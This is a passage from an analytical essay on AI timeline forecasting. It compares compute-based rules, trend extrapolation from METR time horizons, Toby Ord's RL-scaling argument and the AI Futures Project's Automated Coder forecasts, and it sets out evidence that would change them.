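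Another variant allows for diminishing returns. A curve fits the Llama and Qwen results slightly better than a straight line, with an R² of 0.972. In this variant, γ falls as compute rises, so each doubling of the horizon takes more compute than the last. The delay to a one-week horizon at 50% success grows from two years to seven, a much larger change than adding researchers makes. With so few models, though, the bend could easily be peculiar to these two families. If returns increased instead, the main forecast would overstate the delay.

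The rule is less reliable when the split between training and experiments changes. It then holds only if moving compute from one use to the other would make no difference, which, with λ/β at 0.95, requires spending about as much on training as on experiments. In the accounts that Denain and Wu compiled, OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other R&D compute as on final training runs. A company in that position could partly offset a slowdown by raising the share of final runs from 10% to 20%, which would double training compute and cut experiments by only a ninth. On the paper's estimates, this would lengthen the horizon by about 30%, or six weeks of progress at a four-month doubling time, but a company could do it only once or twice.

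### When the constant trend bent

The derivation assumes that the horizon grows at a constant rate, but its growth has sped up since 2024, apparently without a matching speed-up in total compute. In the data that Whitfill and colleagues used, OpenAI's compute and its horizon had grown at nearly the same rate. R&D compute grew perhaps 2.7- to 3.6-fold between 2024 and 2025, so their rule would predict that the horizon doubles every 6.5 to 8.5 months, but the recent doubling time is closer to four months.

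The rule did not predict the change, presumably because it counts every FLOP of R&D compute equally, including the small share spent on reinforcement learning. If the ratio of horizon growth to compute growth can nearly double, it could also fall again.

Whitfill and colleagues also leave out the possibility that AI-run research becomes self-sustaining, and say their model applies only until that happens, if it ever does. In their main model, compute for experiments limits research, so a million automated researchers would add nothing without more chips to experiment on.

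Opinions differ on how likely software progress is to accelerate once AI has taken over AI research. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* puts the probability at about 60%. Its central estimate ranges from well below the threshold for acceleration to several times above it, because researchers have measured so little. If progress does accelerate, a slowdown in compute after AI takes over the research would matter much less than the proportional rule implies, but an earlier slowdown could delay the automation of research.

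### A slowdown while budgets are still growing

Toby Ord expects progress to slow even if companies keep buying compute at the same pace. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (February 2026), he predicted only a little slowing in 2026 and "appreciable slowing in 2027+".

His reason is that recent gains came from RL compute, which was cheap to scale up because companies had used so little of it. He thought it could grow about tenfold more before it matched the compute used for pre-training. GPT-4.5 had shown that developers could afford training runs about ten times larger still, which left room for perhaps another tenfold increase. After that, RL compute could grow only as fast as the whole budget. Two tenfold increases take almost three years at fivefold growth a year, but only eight months at the rate Epoch AI reported for reasoning models in 2025, which was tenfold every four months.

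In *How well does RL scale?* (2025), Ord concludes that more of the remaining progress will have to come from inference and that this lengthens AI timelines. In the later discussion, he said compute scaling was becoming perhaps half as important as it had been, but he avoided turning this into a formula.

Under the proportional rule, Whitfill and colleagues would expect no slowdown in progress until growth in R&D compute slows. Ord expects one when the mix of compute can no longer shift towards its most productive use. Both views treat inputs as the cause of progress, but a chart of total spending would help predict only the first slowdown.

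Ord's prediction is also harder to test than it looks. METR's horizons don't account for cost, so he wouldn't be surprised if they kept rising because developers spent more on inference. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* summarises his view that the METR trend comes largely from much higher spending, with slower gains in performance per dollar. A steady trend in METR's data through 2027 would therefore count against him only if the cost of a task, relative to a person's wages, had not risen much. He also thinks benchmarks have become less representative of other tasks since reasoning models arrived, and he allows that someone may find a new scaling method.

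### By 2030, or much later

Because inputs are limited, some people think that either AI companies will by about 2030 build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most knowledge work, or progress will slow and AGI may take much longer. Funding and the supply of trained researchers can grow at their recent rates for only a few more years. If AI can do AI research by then, progress can continue or accelerate without that growth.

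Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI needs some unknown level of effective compute, and gives each tenfold increase from here a 10% chance of being enough. If compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold a year, or about 1.2 tenfold increases, so the chance of reaching AGI is about 12% in the first year. If both slow to 1.5-fold a year, effective compute grows 2.25-fold, or 0.35 tenfold increases, and the chance falls to about 3.5% a year. At that slower rate, an improvement that used to take two and a half years would take a little over eight.

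This reasoning supports a lower chance of AGI per year after 2030, but not two sharply separated outcomes. Lead times, debt and a shortage of researchers would probably take effect over several years. AI could also speed up research enough to make up for some of the lost growth, but not all of it, so progress would slow without stopping. Someone who thinks progress follows elapsed time would reject the premise and keep the 12%.

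Evidence that spending can keep growing well past 2030 would weaken the argument most. It would also be weaker if AI began to raise research output substantially without more chips. Either would extend the period of high yearly odds. If spending slowed around 2028 and capabilities kept improving at nearly the same rate, there would be no basis for the deadline.

### Models that combine inputs with feedback

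The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that published the scenario *AI 2027*, tries to include both slower inputs and faster research. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts when AI could take over all the coding work at a leading AI company, a milestone it calls Automated Coder. It starts from METR's trend and makes a guess about how long a horizon the milestone requires. It then adjusts the trend for three things:

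- Compute, staff and other inputs may grow more slowly, which would bend the trend downwards.
- AI may speed up AI research, which would bend it upwards.
- Each doubling of the horizon may get easier, because an AI that beats people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon.

With one forecaster's median settings, the group's new model predicts a closely related milestone about five years later than its earlier model did, in December 2031 instead of January 2027. Assumptions about inputs account for about two of those years. Slower growth in compute and staff added about one, and counting experimental compute as a research input added about another. Most of the remaining delay came from lower estimates of how much early AI systems speed up research.

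The assumed shape of the trend matters more, and a forecast can depend mainly on how its author extrapolates that trend even when the model includes compute explicitly. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, reported that replacing his accelerating curve with a plain exponential delayed his forecast for Automated Coder by five years, to 2034. When he also changed the doubling time to four months, the date moved up to 2030.

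Kokotajlo suspected in December 2025 that the faster trend came from the rapid growth of RL and would slow once RL took up most of training compute. He thought a slowdown within a year or two was more likely than not. But new models continued the fast trend, and by April the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had shortened its forecasts. Kokotajlo revised his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four, and his median for Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. His colleague Eli Lifland's median moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

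Part of Kokotajlo's change was independent of the trend. After seeing Claude Opus 4.6, he lowered the horizon he thought the milestone would take, at 80% success, from three years to one. That removes about 1.6 doublings, or six months of progress at the current pace. If compute growth halved and the proportional rule held, the same revision would remove about a year. In a slowdown, any disagreement about the required capability therefore leads to a larger difference in forecast dates.

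In its next update, the AI Futures Project added two ways to estimate the milestone. One extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers. The other extrapolates revenue, using its relationship to the ECI instead of the date, so that slower growth in data centres can slow the projected revenue growth. All three methods gave similar dates. The group finds this encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent forecasts, since the same few people chose the settings and all three methods share the model's assumptions about compute.

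Those assumptions had not changed since December 2025, although one forecaster said he had since come to expect more spending on AI. The forecasts also assume that AI develops as fast as technology allows, so they leave out any slowdown imposed by governments. Regulation or a loss of investor confidence would probably lead to later dates than the model gives.

### Extrapolating from the date alone

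The simplest alternative is to extend the trend and ignore its causes. A forecaster who does this for the horizon needs only a starting point and a doubling time, and doesn't have to guess how much OpenAI will spend in 2029. The group's simplest model of programming speed works this way and uses no measure of compute. Kokotajlo estimates that AI now doubles programmers' speed, that the gain above normal speed doubles every five months, and that Automated Coder corresponds to 20 times normal speed. The gain therefore has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months.

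The AI Futures Project believes that extrapolating trends has a better record than intuition alone. Its suggested rule of thumb is that a trend will continue for about as long as it has lasted so far. METR's series begins in 2019, so in late 2026 the rule would support extending the long-run trend to about 2034. It would support extending the steeper trend, which began in 2024, only to about 2029. Starting from 16 hours, reaching the month-long horizon in the example takes 13.5 months at the recent pace and about two years at the older pace of seven months per doubling. Someone who ignores compute still has to choose which trend to extend, and tends to end up reasoning about inputs to do so.

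Forecasts based on inputs also have a short track record. Some of the first used the brain to estimate how much compute human-level AI would need, and predicted it would arrive when that much became available. In 1988 Moravec expected it by 2010, and he later moved the date to 2040. Ray Kurzweil has predicted 2029 since 1999. The AI Futures Project thinks these forecasts hold up well compared with others from the time. That comparison is fair, but 2010 passed without human-level AI, and 2029 and 2040 haven't arrived.

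Forecasters who use compute to predict AI progress more than a few years ahead have to predict compute first. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, built an economic model of AI development that originally predicted AGI in 2040. When the AI Futures Project updated it with newer data on compute and algorithms, which had both grown faster than expected, the date moved to the late 2020s or early 2030s. The model's relationship between inputs and capability may have been right, but the forecast was off by about a decade because the inputs were wrong.

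The advantage of forecasting progress from inputs such as compute is that the forecast can account for governments limiting chip sales or investors cutting funding. An extrapolation from the date predicts the same progress whether or not these things happen.

### Evidence that would change the forecasts

A clear, lasting slowdown in R&D compute across the leading developers would be the most informative event. If the horizon had been doubling every four months and compute growth then halved, plain extrapolation predicts an eightfold increase over the next year, while the proportional rule predicts about 2.8-fold. After two years, the predictions are 64-fold and 8-fold. A gap that large should be visible even with slow adjustment and noisy measurements. If the horizon kept growing at the same pace for two or three years, that would be strong evidence against Whitfill and colleagues, unless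 AI had begun to do much of the research. If the horizon slowed soon after compute did, and no other cause was apparent, people who extrapolate from the date would have to stop assuming a constant rate.

If progress slowed while R&D compute kept growing as fast as before, that would support Ord's view instead and count against both the proportional rule and the plain trend.

Kokotajlo would also watch AI revenue. He would expect Automated Coder sooner if revenue grew fourfold or more in 2026, and later if it only doubled. You and Bye estimate that the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew 3.5-fold in the first eight months of the year, well ahead of the pace needed for fourfold growth. Kokotajlo also wants repeated measurements of how much AI speeds up programmers, which would track the effect on research more directly than the horizon does.

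METR may stop measuring time horizons before they can settle the question. Longer tasks cost more to design, and METR has to pay skilled people for weeks or months to establish how long each one takes. Kokotajlo worried that METR would have more or less given up measuring horizons by 2027, before OpenAI's compute growth is projected to slow. The ECI could be used instead, since it has recently grown by about 15 points a year, and halving that rate would leave it 15 points below the earlier trend after two years.
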